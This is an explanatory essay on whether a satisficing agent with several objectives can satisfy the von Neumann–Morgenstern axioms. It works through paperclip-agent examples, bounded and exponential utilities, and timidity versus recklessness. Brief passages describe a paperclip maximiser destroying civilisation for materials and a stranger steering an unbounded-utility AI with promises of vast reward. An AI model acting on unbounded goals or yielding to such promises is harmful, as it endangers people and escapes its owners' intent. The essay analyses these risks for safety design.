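# Can a satisficing agent with several objectives satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms?

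## What do the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms ask, and what is satisficing?

The von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) axioms are four conditions on an agent's preferences between gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent meets all four exactly when it ranks gambles by the expected value of a single number assigned to each outcome. Many economists and AI researchers treat the axioms as the standard of rational choice under risk. Satisficing means settling for an option that is good enough. Herbert Simon proposed it in the 1950s as a more realistic account of choice than the search for the best option.

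The VNM theorem describes an agent that maximizes a single quantity, while a satisficing agent may have several separate standards and no reason to exceed any of them. Whether one agent can fit both descriptions depends on exactly what the axioms require and on the kind of satisficing.

### Outcomes, lotteries and preferences

Suppose the owner of a small workshop tells an artificial agent to make 100 paperclips. The owner also wants the agent to avoid harm, spend little, and leave other people's options open, for instance by not buying all the wire in town. These four concerns are the agent's objectives, the measurable things it cares about. An outcome is a full description of how things turn out. In this example, it is a list with one level for each objective, such as 100 clips made, nobody hurt, $20 spent, and no options closed off.

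An agent usually has to choose a plan without knowing exactly what outcome it will produce. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. For example, a plan that uses an unreliable machine might give a 90% chance of 100 clips and a 10% chance of 40, with the other objectives at the same levels either way. The outcomes of a lottery can also be lotteries. If A and C are lotteries and p is a probability, then pA + (1 − p)C is the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

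A preference is a comparison between two lotteries. A ≽ B means the agent finds A at least as good as B, and A ~ B means it finds them equally good.

### The four axioms

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) state the axioms compactly in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, a paper on whether every goal can be expressed as a reward to maximise.

Completeness requires that, for all lotteries A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. Someone choosing between an apple and a banana may prefer one or be equally happy with either, but completeness rules out having no view. Bowling and colleagues contrast indifference between fruits with virtues such as justice and mercy, which some philosophers think nobody can rank against each other at all. They also note that Robert Aumann developed a version of the theory without this axiom in 1962.

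Transitivity requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. For example, a person who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water must prefer tea to water.

Continuity requires that if A ≽ B ≽ C, then there is some probability p for which pA + (1 − p)C ~ B. For example, a shopper can buy a kettle next door (B), or drive across town and either get the same kettle for less (A) or die in a crash on the way (C). She drives if the risk of a crash is small enough and buys next door if it is large enough, so she is indifferent at some risk in between. A shopper who would not accept any chance of a crash, however small, for a cheaper kettle would violate continuity.

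The independence axiom requires that, for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. Bowling and colleagues give the example of two coins with the same weighting. One yields an apple on heads and chocolate on tails, the other a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Anyone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer to flip the apple coin, whatever the weighting, because the coins differ only in what they yield on heads. Early readers of von Neumann and Morgenstern doubted this axiom most.

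### The theorem

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, a number for each outcome, such that the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility. For a lottery that gives outcome x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on, the expected utility is

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

and A ≽ B holds exactly when the expected utility of A is at least that of B.

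The utilities come from the agent's choices between gambles. If the best outcome in the workshop is 100 clips with nobody hurt, and the worst is no clips and an injury, we can set their utilities at 1 and 0. Continuity implies that the agent is indifferent between an intermediate outcome, such as 60 clips with nobody hurt, and a gamble that gives the best outcome with some probability and the worst otherwise. If that probability is 80%, the intermediate outcome has utility 0.8. Independence then lets us replace every outcome in a complicated lottery with its matching gamble, without changing how good the agent considers the lottery. This reduces the lottery to one overall chance of getting the best outcome, which is its expected utility. Completeness and transitivity guarantee that all the comparisons fit into a single ranking.

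The utility function is unique up to scale and starting point ("up to positive affine transformations"). Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, changes no preference. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. A utility of zero therefore has no special meaning, and no outcome is "twice as good" as another in any absolute sense. Differences in utility can still be compared. In the workshop, going from the worst outcome to 60 safe clips raises utility four times as much as going from 60 safe clips to the best outcome.

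Other changes to the numbers do alter preferences. With the utilities above, the agent prefers 60 clips for certain (0.8) to a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst (0.7). Squaring all the utilities keeps the outcomes in the same order, but the sure 60 clips now score 0.64 and the gamble still scores 0.7, so the agent switches to the gamble. The curve of a utility function therefore reflects which risks the agent will take. If utility has an upper bound, no rescaling can remove it, so boundedness is also a real feature of the agent's preferences.

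### What the theorem leaves open

The axioms don't limit how many things an agent can care about. An outcome can be a list of four levels or four hundred, and the single number assigned to it can reflect all of them. Bowling and colleagues treat an outcome as the whole history of what an agent observed and did, step by step, so preferences may depend on how a result came about as well as on the result.

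The axioms also leave the shape of the utility function open. It may keep rising with the number of paperclips, flatten out at 100, or fall again past 100. The four axioms give each complete history a utility, but they don't guarantee that this utility is a sum of rewards that each depend only on the agent's latest step, even if later rewards are allowed to count for less. To guarantee that, Bowling and colleagues had to add a fifth axiom in their paper on rewards, about how preferences behave when the same step comes before two different histories.

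The theorem also doesn't specify how the agent reaches its choices. An agent can satisfy the axioms without storing a utility function or multiplying anything by a probability, as long as its preferences are the same as if it did. The economist Milton Friedman defended economic models on this ground in 1953, arguing that accurate predictions matter more than realistic assumptions. *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs's (2022) survey of more than sixty years of research, contrasts his view with that of Simon, who wanted to model the decision process as well as the resulting choices.

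### Simon's account of satisficing

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon criticized "economic man", the decision maker of textbook theory who knows the options, has a complete ranking of the results and computes which option is best. Simon saw no evidence that people perform these computations when a choice is at all complex. He proposed simpler procedures that a creature with limited knowledge and computing power could carry out.

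One of them is to sort results into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Simon's example is a person selling a house who treats $15,000 as the dividing line. The pay-off V(s) of a result s is 1 if it is satisfactory and 0 if it is not. Simon called the dividing line, or target, the aspiration level. The agent then looks for an option whose possible results are all satisfactory, without using probabilities or comparing the satisfactory results with one another. Simon tried the method on two chess positions in which sixteen moves allowed about 10²⁴ legal continuations, and found that examining fewer than 100 was enough.

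Satisficing also describes how an agent searches. People often come across their options one at a time, and a satisficing agent takes the first one that meets its targets. For example, a chess player who finds a forced mate plays it without checking for another. These targets, called aspiration levels, change with experience. They rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when such options are scarce, and the lower targets make the search more likely to end with an acceptable option.

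For an agent with several objectives, Simon's rule sets a separate target for each. He described someone comparing two jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness of work and prestige, values that in his words "do not have a common denominator". If Vᵢ is the level of objective i and kᵢ its target, a result is satisfactory when Vᵢ ≥ kᵢ for every i. The rule needs no exchange rate between salary and climate, and Simon thought people generally have none. Completeness, by contrast, requires the agent to rank a job with high pay and bad weather against one with low pay and sunshine. As Artinger and colleagues read Simon, separate targets are the more realistic version of his idea, because they let a person judge each attribute on its own.

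Simon (1967) returned to multiple needs in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, which describes a nervous system that works on one goal at a time. Some mechanisms end work on each goal so that none monopolises the system, and another interrupts that work when an urgent need arises.

The word "satisficing" dates from a 1956 paper. According to Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, Simon formed it from "satisfy" and "suffice" and illustrated it with a mathematical model of an animal looking for food. They study an agent that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. They distinguish two ideas that the word combines: satisfaction, meaning the reward is above a threshold, and sufficiency, meaning the agent is confident enough that it is.

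That separation matters when plans are risky, because "good enough" can then mean several things. Simon's 1953 draft of *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* lists three possible rules: every possible result must reach the target, the expected result must reach it, or the chance of falling short must stay below some small limit. Suppose the target is 100 paperclips, and a plan gives 110 with probability 95% and none with probability 5%. The plan fails the first rule because it might give none. It passes the second because its expected result is 104.5 paperclips. It passes the third for an agent that tolerates a 5% risk of falling short, but fails for one that tolerates only 1%.

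### A way of choosing, or a feature of what the agent wants

Simon anticipated the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 for the house to $16,000, even if both prices are satisfactory. His replies suggest two different meanings of satisficing.

Offers may arrive in sequence, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Here the seller does want more money, and uses the target to decide when to stop. In an appendix, Simon worked out the best target for a seller who knows the probabilities of future offers. It equals the average price the seller can expect after refusing today's offer and using the best targets from then on. Suppose each day brings one offer of $14,000, $16,000 or $18,000, all equally likely, and the house must be sold by the third day. On the last day the seller accepts any offer, so the expected price is $16,000. The target is therefore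 $16,000 on the second day and about $16,700 on the first. This seller looks like a satisficer but maximises expected money. Simon added that few sellers know the probabilities, and that most start with a high target and adjust it as offers come in.

The other reply treats satisficing as a feature of the seller's preferences, not of the search. If extra money is worth much less to the seller once the price is high, a pay-off of 0 below the threshold and 1 above it may be a fair approximation to the seller's real utility.

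Two paperclip-making agents illustrate the difference between satisficing and maximizing a capped utility. The satisficer always prefers more clips but accepts the first plan it finds that promises at least 100. The maximizer examines every plan and picks the one with the highest utility, but clips beyond 100 add nothing to its utility. Given a plan for 100 clips and a plan for 150, the satisficer takes whichever it finds first. The maximizer is indifferent to the extra clips, so it chooses based on harm or cost. If two plans reach 100 clips with probabilities of 99% and 99.9% and are otherwise equal, a satisficer that accepts anything above 95% again takes the first it finds, while the maximizer chooses the 99.9% plan. Capping the maximizer's utility at 100 clips doesn't limit the effort it puts into getting them.

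The VNM axioms are conditions on preferences, so they apply directly to the agent with the ceiling. For the searching agent, we first have to work out what preferences, if any, its choices reveal. The axioms also apply only to lotteries whose outcomes and probabilities are all given, and Artinger and colleagues find that satisficing usually does worse than optimising under those conditions. Its successes come in problems where nobody can list the outcomes or compute the best option. Leonard Savage, the statistician who gave expected utility theory one of its standard forms, placed such problems outside the theory.

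### The 2018 proposal

Paperclips are a stock example in AI safety, used to warn against unlimited goals. *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the usual contrast with a satisficer. A system whose reward grows without end as it makes more paperclips has a reason to destroy civilisation for the raw materials. A satisficer whose reward stops growing at 100 paperclips can pick at random among the actions that yield at least 100. This satisficer mixes the two senses of the term, since it has both a ceiling on reward and a rule for choosing among acceptable actions.

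In July 2018 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the programmer Vladimir Slepnev opened the fourth round of the AI Alignment Prize, a competition that the researcher Paul Christiano funded. The round was open to technical, philosophical and strategic ideas on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018). Roland Pihlakas entered an essay, *Exponentially diminishing returns and conjunctive goals*, which did not win a prize. *Announcement* reports ten entries and four prizes, including one to Alexander Turner for a method of penalising an agent's side effects.

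Pihlakas complained that discussion of AI safety had focused too much on naive maximisers, and offered "a concrete VNM-rational formula" for satisficing agents instead. The formula combines diminishing returns with conjunctive goals. Diminishing returns mean that each further unit of an objective adds less utility than the one before. Conjunctive goals must all be met, so plenty of one does not make up for failure in another. His test case is an agent that has made its 100 paperclips but recounts them forever, because it can never be certain that there are exactly 100 and each count makes it slightly surer. According to Pihlakas, the formula easily solves this because rechecking has diminishing returns. He also claimed that it lets designers specify how an agent should fulfil many common-sense considerations at once, or at least trade them off, and that such agents might even be safer than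 humans.

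## Can an agent with several bounded objectives satisfy the axioms?

Yes, an agent with several bounded objectives satisfies all four VNM axioms if it ranks lotteries by the expected value of a single number computed from the levels in each outcome. The agent can compute that number by any rule, including one with ceilings, targets and diminishing returns.

### The proof

The agent finds lottery A at least as good as lottery B exactly when U(A) ≥ U(B), where U denotes expected utility. Completeness holds because, of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other. Transitivity holds because if U(A) ≥ U(B) and U(B) ≥ U(C), then U(A) ≥ U(C).

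The other two axioms follow from a fact about averages. If a lottery gives A with probability p and C otherwise, then

U(pA + (1 − p)C) = pU(A) + (1 − p)U(C).

Independence holds because mixing A and B with the same C doesn't change their order. If each mixture gives C with probability 1 − p, the terms in C cancel, and the utilities of the two mixtures differ by p(U(A) − U(B)). Since p is positive, the mixture with A is at least as good as the mixture with B exactly when A is at least as good as B.

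For continuity, suppose A ≽ B ≽ C. If U(A) is greater than U(C), the probability that makes the agent indifferent is

p = (U(B) − U(C)) / (U(A) − U(C)),

which lies between 0 and 1 because U(B) lies between the other two. If U(A) equals U(C), all three lotteries are equally good and any p works.

This is the easy direction of the VNM theorem, from a utility function to the axioms. It confirms the claim in *Exponentially diminishing returns and conjunctive goals* that a satisficing agent can follow a VNM-rational formula, if "satisficing" describes what the agent wants. It also shows that the claim is weak, since a great many other formulas would satisfy the axioms too.

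### A paperclip agent with four objectives

One simple utility function with diminishing returns and ceilings is

u = w₁(1 − exp(−x₁)) + w₂(1 − exp(−x₂)) + …

Here xᵢ is the level of objective i, wᵢ is its weight, and exp(−x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power −x. Each term is 0 at level 0, 63% of its weight at level 1, and 95% at level 3. The weight is a ceiling that the term approaches but never reaches.

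Suppose the workshop agent measures clips in batches of 25. It sets safety at level 3 if nobody is hurt and 0 if someone is. It measures money as one level for each $10 left from a $50 budget, and options as the number of suppliers in town that still have wire. A careful plan makes 100 clips for $20, hurts nobody and leaves three suppliers with wire.

| Objective | Level x | Weight w | w(1 − exp(−x)) |
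|---|---|---|---|
| Clips | 4 | 1 | 0.982 |
| Safety | 3 | 3 | 2.851 |
| Money | 3 | 1 | 0.950 |
| Options | 3 | 1 | 0.950 |
| Total | | 6 | 5.733 |

A faster plan makes 1,000 clips at the same cost, with a 2% chance of an injury. The extra 900 clips raise the first term from 0.982 to almost 1, but the risk lowers the expected value of the safety term from 2.851 to 2.794. The total falls to 5.694, so the agent prefers the careful plan. It would accept the faster plan only if the risk of injury were below 0.64%, and adding more clips would barely raise that limit. An agent that valued each batch of clips at a constant 1 would gain 36 from the extra clips, and would take the faster plan even if an injury were certain.

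These numbers illustrate independence and continuity. Suppose either plan can go ahead only if a delivery arrives, which has a 50% chance, and that both plans end in the same outcome if it doesn't. The careful plan's lead shrinks from 0.039 to 0.019, but the agent still prefers it, as independence requires. Continuity requires that the agent be indifferent between 50 safe clips for certain and some gamble between 100 safe clips and an outcome with no clips and an injury. If money and options are the same throughout, this happens when the chance of the 100 clips is about 97%.

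An agent can also combine its objectives by taking their product or minimum instead of their sum. Either method still assigns one number to each outcome, so the same proof applies.

### Two exponential formulas, one set of preferences

Exponential terms of this kind appear in research on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. In 2020, Matthias Rolf proposed the function −exp(−x) for each objective, under the name "multi-objective reward exponentials", or MORE. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas used 1 − exp(−x) and called it "exponential loss aversion" in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (2022).

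The two utility functions express the same preferences because, with weights, Rolf's version is lower by the same constant, w₁ + w₂ + …, in every outcome. In the workshop, the careful plan scores −0.267 instead of 5.733, and the faster plan scores −0.306 instead of 5.694. The gap is still 0.039, and the limit on the risk of injury is still 0.64%.

Smith and colleagues added the 1 so that a level of zero would score zero. They wanted the sign of the score to show whether an action is better than doing nothing, though they described the change as a minor difference from Rolf's function. A VNM agent doesn't need that sign, because it can compare the utility of acting with the utility of doing nothing. The constant would matter to an agent that collected the score at every step and could choose how many steps to take, because each extra step would add the constant again.

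Al-Husaini and Rolf (2022), in *Getting Priorities Right*, give some objectives priority by subtracting a constant c from the objective's level x, so that its term becomes −exp(−(x − c)). This equals −exp(c) × exp(−x), so the priority is a weight of exp(c). In their experiments, they set c at 5 for the agent's energy and physical health and at 0 for its curiosity, which gives each of the first two about 148 times the weight of curiosity.

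### Targets that an agent can overshoot

With either exponential formula, more is always slightly better. The workshop agent values 150 clips at 0.998 and 100 clips at 0.982, so it takes the extra 50 if they cost nothing. Pihlakas, in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, argues for a stricter standard, drawn from the way living things keep temperature or hunger within a range. Each objective has a set point, and too much counts as a failure just as too little does. Writing t for the set point, each objective contributes

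−w(x − t)².

With a set point of 100 clips and a weight of 0.01, 100 clips score 0, 90 and 110 both score −1, and 150 score −25. Because misses are squared, missing one set point by 10 lowers the total score ten times as much as missing ten equally weighted set points by 1 each. Pihlakas compares this with regression in statistics, where squaring the errors stops a fitted line from matching most points closely while missing a few badly.

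The set-point agent also cares about variation. Its expected score on one objective is −w times the sum of the level's variance and the squared distance between the average level and the target. A coin toss between 80 and 120 clips averages exactly 100 but scores −4. The agent would rather make 90 clips for certain. The axioms allow this preference about risk because each outcome still has a single score.

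Smith and colleagues also tested a mixture of the two approaches. They gave safety objectives a squared penalty for any departure from the desired value and counted performance objectives in direct proportion to their level. Such an agent can satisfy the axioms even though only some of its objectives have a ceiling.

### Four conditions

The proof assumes that each outcome has a fixed number and that each lottery's value is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' numbers. A sensible-looking formula can fail to meet this assumption, but four conditions are enough to guarantee it.

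**The levels belong to the outcome.** Suppose the owner tells the agent to keep the risk of injury below 1%. In any one outcome, either somebody is hurt or nobody is, so the risk is a property of the plan. An agent that scores plans by whether they stay under the limit is therefore not averaging a score over outcomes. An outcome's score can still depend on how the agent worked, since that is part of the outcome's history.

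**The agent combines the objectives before averaging.** Suppose an agent has two equally weighted objectives, scores each level x as 1 − exp(−x), and adds the scores. A coin toss decides whether the levels are 4 and 0 or 0 and 4. Each outcome scores 0.982, so the toss is worth 0.982. If the agent averages the levels first, it gets a level of 2 on each objective and a total score of 1.729. It then rates the toss far above either outcome, although one objective is certain to get nothing. This breaks independence, which requires a toss between two equally good outcomes to be exactly as good as each of them.

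The published agents average over possible outcomes before applying their functions. Al-Husaini and Rolf apply the exponential to the expected total of future rewards for each objective, and Smith and colleagues apply their functions to learned estimates of such totals. One of the researchers confirmed this in the discussion under *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, explaining that their agents merge the objectives only when they select an action. Applying the function first and then averaging gives what is called the "expected scalarized return" in reinforcement learning, and *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives an algorithm that approximately maximises it. The two orders agree when outcomes are certain, as they are for most moves in the small test worlds of Smith and colleagues. When outcomes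 are uncertain, an agent that averages first can violate the axioms even if it uses Rolf's function, which is a valid VNM utility when applied before averaging.

**A VNM agent will accept a small enough risk of any loss in exchange for a gain elsewhere.** The workshop agent accepts up to a 0.64% risk of injury for a very large number of clips. Multiplying the weight on safety by 1,000 cuts that limit to 0.00064%, and larger weights can bring it as close to zero as the designer likes, but no finite weight makes it zero. A rule that no number of clips can justify any added risk of injury violates the continuity axiom. Pihlakas considers giving such absolute priority to a constraint like "don't kill humans", and warns that this may cause extreme losses on everything ranked lower.

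To satisfy the axioms, an agent's targets must not depend on the options it is offered. Suppose its target is the average output of the available plans. Adding a plan for 10,000 clips then raises the target against which it judges all the others. This may reverse its ranking of two plans even if it doesn't choose the new one, so no fixed utility function describes the agent. A target can still vary with facts that are part of the outcome, such as the day of the week. An agent may aim for 100 clips on weekdays and 50 on Sundays.

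### Is a ceiling necessary?

None of the four conditions includes a bound on utility. The original VNM theorem covers lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes, and its proof works even if utility is unbounded, because a finite sum of finite numbers is finite and so every such lottery has an expected utility.

The axioms can fail when a gamble has infinitely many possible outcomes. The standard example is the St Petersburg gamble, which offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of utility, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. Suppose the agent compares a certain 1,000 units with a mixture of the gamble and nothing. Any positive chance of the gamble gives the mixture infinite expected utility, and a zero chance gives it none, so no probability makes the agent indifferent, which violates continuity. Independence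 fails too. The agent prefers a certain 2 units to a certain 1, but if each is mixed with a 50% chance of the gamble, both mixtures have infinite expected utility and the agent has no preference between them.

Diminishing returns alone don't prevent this. Daniel Bernoulli proposed them to solve the original version of the gamble, which paid in money, but *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* (2019) explains that the prizes can grow faster than their usefulness declines. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, the prizes only have to be large enough for the logarithms to double each time. A ceiling on utility does prevent it, because no prize can then provide the utility that the later terms require. *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* states the general result that an agent that maximises expected utility over such lotteries must have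 a bounded utility function.

The bound has to hold below as well as above, and here the exponential formulas have a problem. They have a ceiling but no floor. Suppose a plan leaves one objective short of level zero by an amount s, so that x = −s, and that s has an exponential distribution with mean 1. This is an unremarkable kind of risk. Half the time the shortfall is less than 0.7, and it exceeds 10 only about once in 22,000 cases. The probability density of s is exp(−s), and Rolf's function gives a score of −exp(s). The expected score is

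−∫ exp(s) exp(−s) ds = −∫ 1 ds = −∞,

with both integrals running from 0 to infinity. The penalty grows exactly as fast as the probability shrinks, so every further unit of depth adds another 1 to the expected loss. If the mean shortfall is m and m is below 1, the expected score is −1/(1 − m), which gives −2 for a mean of 0.5 and −100 for a mean of 0.99. At 1 and above it is always minus infinity. The agent can't tell a plan with a mean shortfall of 1 from a plan with a mean of 2, although the second is plainly worse. Adding 1 to the function makes no difference.

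Putting a floor under the score fixes this. Suppose the penalty stops growing once the shortfall reaches 10, where it is about 22,000. The plan with a mean shortfall of 1 then scores −11 and the plan with a mean of 2 scores about −296, so the agent ranks them correctly. The set-point formula also needs a floor, since −w(x − t)² has a ceiling of 0 but no lower limit, and its expectation is minus infinity whenever the variance is infinite. *Utilitarianism is irrational or self-undermining*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggests instead applying a smooth function such as arctan, which levels off in both directions, and maximising its expected value. Some objectives, such as the number of clips made, don't need an added floor because they can't fall below zero.

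The drawback of a floor at 10 is that the agent treats any larger shortfall as no worse than 10. Facing a certain shortfall of 10, it would instead accept a gamble with a 99.9% chance of a shortfall of a million and a 0.1% chance of a shortfall of 9. Lowering the floor to 100 makes such cases rarer but gives unlikely disasters more influence on the score. The plan with a mean shortfall of 1 now scores −101, and 91 of those points come from shortfalls with a 1 in 22,000 chance of occurring.

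Some theorists doubt that an agent must be able to evaluate every infinite lottery, as Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory requires. *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) traces the bound on utility in Savage's theory to the assumptions that the possible states of the world can be divided into infinitely many non-negligible parts and that the agent has preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to states. *Utility need not be bounded*, a post by a critic of the usual argument for a bound, compares gambles without an expected utility to mathematical functions without an integral, since nobody insists that every function have one. The post adds that choosing Savage's axioms because they imply a bound would be circular.

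*Unbounded Expected Utility* (Fishburn, 1975) makes this position precise with axioms that admit some infinite lotteries and allow unbounded utility, provided that every lottery in the collection has a finite expected utility. A commenter on *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* took a similar view informally, accepting unbounded utilities if extreme events are improbable enough. For an agent with Rolf's function, that would mean admitting shortfalls with a mean of 0.5 and excluding those with a mean of 1. The objection is logically sound, but a designer who relies on it has to know that the agent will never meet, or believe it has met, a lottery outside the collection. With a floor and a ceiling, the designer doesn't need to know this.

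### The price of a ceiling

A ceiling has consequences even for lotteries with two outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) introduce these consequences with a story in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for 10 years that works with probability 0.999, then one for 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Every trade looks excellent, because it multiplies the years by 10 and cuts the probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

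Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for ranking such prospects must be timid, reckless or intransitive, all of which are unattractive. A timid theory sometimes ranks a prospect above every alternative that offers a larger prize at a slightly lower probability, however large the prize. Under a reckless theory, for any sure prize and any tiny probability, some larger prize at that probability is better. A VNM agent is transitive, so it must be timid or reckless. Beckstead and Thomas show that an agent that maximises expected utility is timid exactly when the utility of prizes has an upper bound, and reckless exactly when it doesn't.

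The function 1 − exp(−x) is therefore timid. At x = 10, its value is below the ceiling by exp(−10), or about 1/22,000. An offer of a larger prize with a chance q of falling to zero is worth at most 1 − q, however large the prize, so the agent refuses it if q is more than about 1 in 22,000. This limit shrinks as the agent's starting level rises, from about 1 in 55 at x = 4, the level of 100 clips in the workshop, to about 1 in 485 million at x = 20.

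An owner who needs 100 paperclips will be glad that the agent turns down a gamble with a 98% chance of a million clips and a 2% chance of none. A limit is harder to defend for goods such as lives saved, which Beckstead and Thomas discuss. They start with a plan that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. An improved plan is just as likely to go ahead, and if it does, it has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 people and a 1% chance of saving only 999. The next plan raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the plan has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. Each change looks like a clear improvement, yet a timid theory can rank the last plan no higher than the first.

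Timidity can also make a choice depend on things that it doesn't affect. If value has a ceiling and distant galaxies already contain a great many happy lives, helping people here adds almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas find this absurd, and *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) treats their point as one of two recent arguments for accepting recklessness. The objection has less force against an agent with a limited task, because its objective can be the number of clips it delivers to the owner. If the objective were the number of clips in the world, a full warehouse in another country would make the workshop's order nearly worthless to the agent.

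Another problem is that a ceiling on utility, though it rules out long shots at enormous prizes, can encourage other long shots when an agent is probably already close to the ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the past was good, the world is already near the maximum, and a modest benefit to everybody alive adds almost no utility. If the conspiracy was real, the world is far from the maximum, and helping a few people adds a lot. An agent with a bounded utility function may therefore prefer helping a few people in the very unlikely case to helping everybody in the likely one.

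The main defense of ceilings is that without them, tiny probabilities would determine an agent's choices. Robert Aumann argued that if utility is unbounded, there is some prize for which a person should give up a long and happy life at almost any odds. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* accepts this argument against unbounded utility but suggests a different solution, in which the long and happy life has infinite utility and nothing is better. This removes the finite exchange rate, so continuity fails. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) assigns different infinite values to different gambles, so it too must drop continuity unless it allows infinitely small probabilities.

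Recklessness causes problems for an agent's reasoning as well as its choices. Suppose a reckless agent faces two independent St Petersburg gambles. Whatever finite result the first gamble gives, the agent would then prefer the second gamble to that result. Yet beforehand the two gambles have the same possible results with the same probabilities, so the second can't be better. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory faces a version of this problem, including theories that don't use expected utility. They also show that, under weak further assumptions, a reckless agent prefers any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward.

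In practice, a stranger could also steer an AI agent with unbounded utility by promising it a vast reward, as Razdan points out in *Bounding the Long Tail*, a short preprint without experiments. If the agent gives the promise a probability p of being true, the stranger need only name a reward large enough for p times its utility to exceed the utility lost by obeying. If utility lies between 0 and 1, the promise is worth at most p. Razdan still prefers that agents ignore probabilities below some threshold, partly because he finds a bound on utility ad hoc. Such a threshold violates independence, because mixing two plans with a third can push a probability below it and erase a preference the agent had before.

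Smith and colleagues avoided ceilings for a different reason. They expected an agent with a bounded function to usually ignore any objective that is always positive, because further gains there add so little. For positive levels, their preferred function rises as the logarithm of x + 1, ever more slowly but without limit. An agent with this function is reckless in principle, but the prizes it requires soon become absurdly large as the chance of winning shrinks. To give up a certain 10, it requires a prize of about 26 billion at a 1 in 10 chance, and roughly 10¹⁰⁴ at a 1 in 100 chance. Someone could promise the second prize, even though no physical workshop could deliver it.

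If an agent maximizes a weighted sum of its objectives, one objective without an upper bound is enough to make it reckless, because a large enough gain on that objective outweighs the worst possible result on any objective with a lower bound. For example, if the paperclip term has no upper bound and the safety term has a lower bound, the agent will accept a guaranteed injury for enough paperclips.

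## How can the objectives be combined so that none is neglected?

An agent can satisfy the axioms by maximizing either the expected sum or the expected product of its objectives, but the two lead to different behavior when one objective does badly. To choose between them, a designer has to decide how success on one objective should affect the value of success on another. In the 1960s and 1970s, decision analysts worked out which way of combining objectives follows from each choice.

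Two lotteries show how the main rules differ. Suppose the workshop agent has only two goals, to make 100 clips and to avoid injuring anyone. Lottery A has a 50% chance that the agent meets both goals and a 50% chance that it meets neither. Under lottery B, the agent always meets exactly one goal, with a 50% chance for each. Both lotteries give each goal a 50% chance of success, but the agent can meet both goals only in A.

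### Adding the objectives

The additive form of utility is

u(x₁, x₂, …) = k₁u₁(x₁) + k₂u₂(x₂) + …

where uᵢ is a utility function for objective i alone and kᵢ is its weight. The weighted sum of exponentials is one example. Fishburn (1965), in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, found a condition on preferences that produces this form. The agent must compare lotteries only by the probabilities they give to the levels of each objective taken separately, and must not care which levels occur together. Such an agent is indifferent between A and B.

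For two objectives the proof is short. Call the worst level of each objective 0, and give the outcome (0, 0) a utility of 0. A coin toss between (x₁, x₂) and (0, 0) gives each objective the same probabilities as a toss between (x₁, 0) and (0, x₂), so the agent finds the two tosses equally good:

½u(x₁, x₂) + ½u(0, 0) = ½u(x₁, 0) + ½u(0, x₂).

Doubling both sides gives u(x₁, x₂) = u(x₁, 0) + u(0, x₂), which is one function of x₁ plus one function of x₂.

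Fishburn didn't need to assume that utility is continuous or that the levels are numbers, so an objective can have only two levels, such as "hurt" and "not hurt". He assumed that every combination of levels is possible, but a real workshop can't make 1,000 clips and also keep its whole budget. According to *Decomposition of utility functions on subsets of product sets*, the standard theorem on sums and products needs two further conditions when some combinations are impossible, though many practical problems satisfy them.

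### Letting one objective affect the value of another

Utility independence is a weaker condition than Fishburn's. An objective is utility independent of the others if the agent's preferences between gambles on that objective alone don't depend on the levels of the others. If paperclips are utility independent of injuries, an agent that prefers 60 clips for certain to a 70% chance of 100 when nobody is hurt must have the same preference when somebody is hurt. It may still care much less about clips in one case than in the other.

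If each of two objectives is utility independent of the other, the utility function must be additive or multiplicative, as Keeney (1975) explains in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, a survey of the method and its uses. To see why, put each objective's utility and the total on a scale from 0 to 1. Hold the clips at some level and vary safety. The total must rise in a straight line with the utility of safety, because two utility functions that express the same preferences can differ only in scale and starting point. The same is true if we hold safety fixed and vary the clips. Only one kind of function is straight in both directions:

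u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂.

Here k₁ is the value of fully achieving the first objective while the second is at its worst, and k₂ is the value of the reverse case. The last term is a bonus for achieving both, or a deduction if k₁ + k₂ is more than 1.

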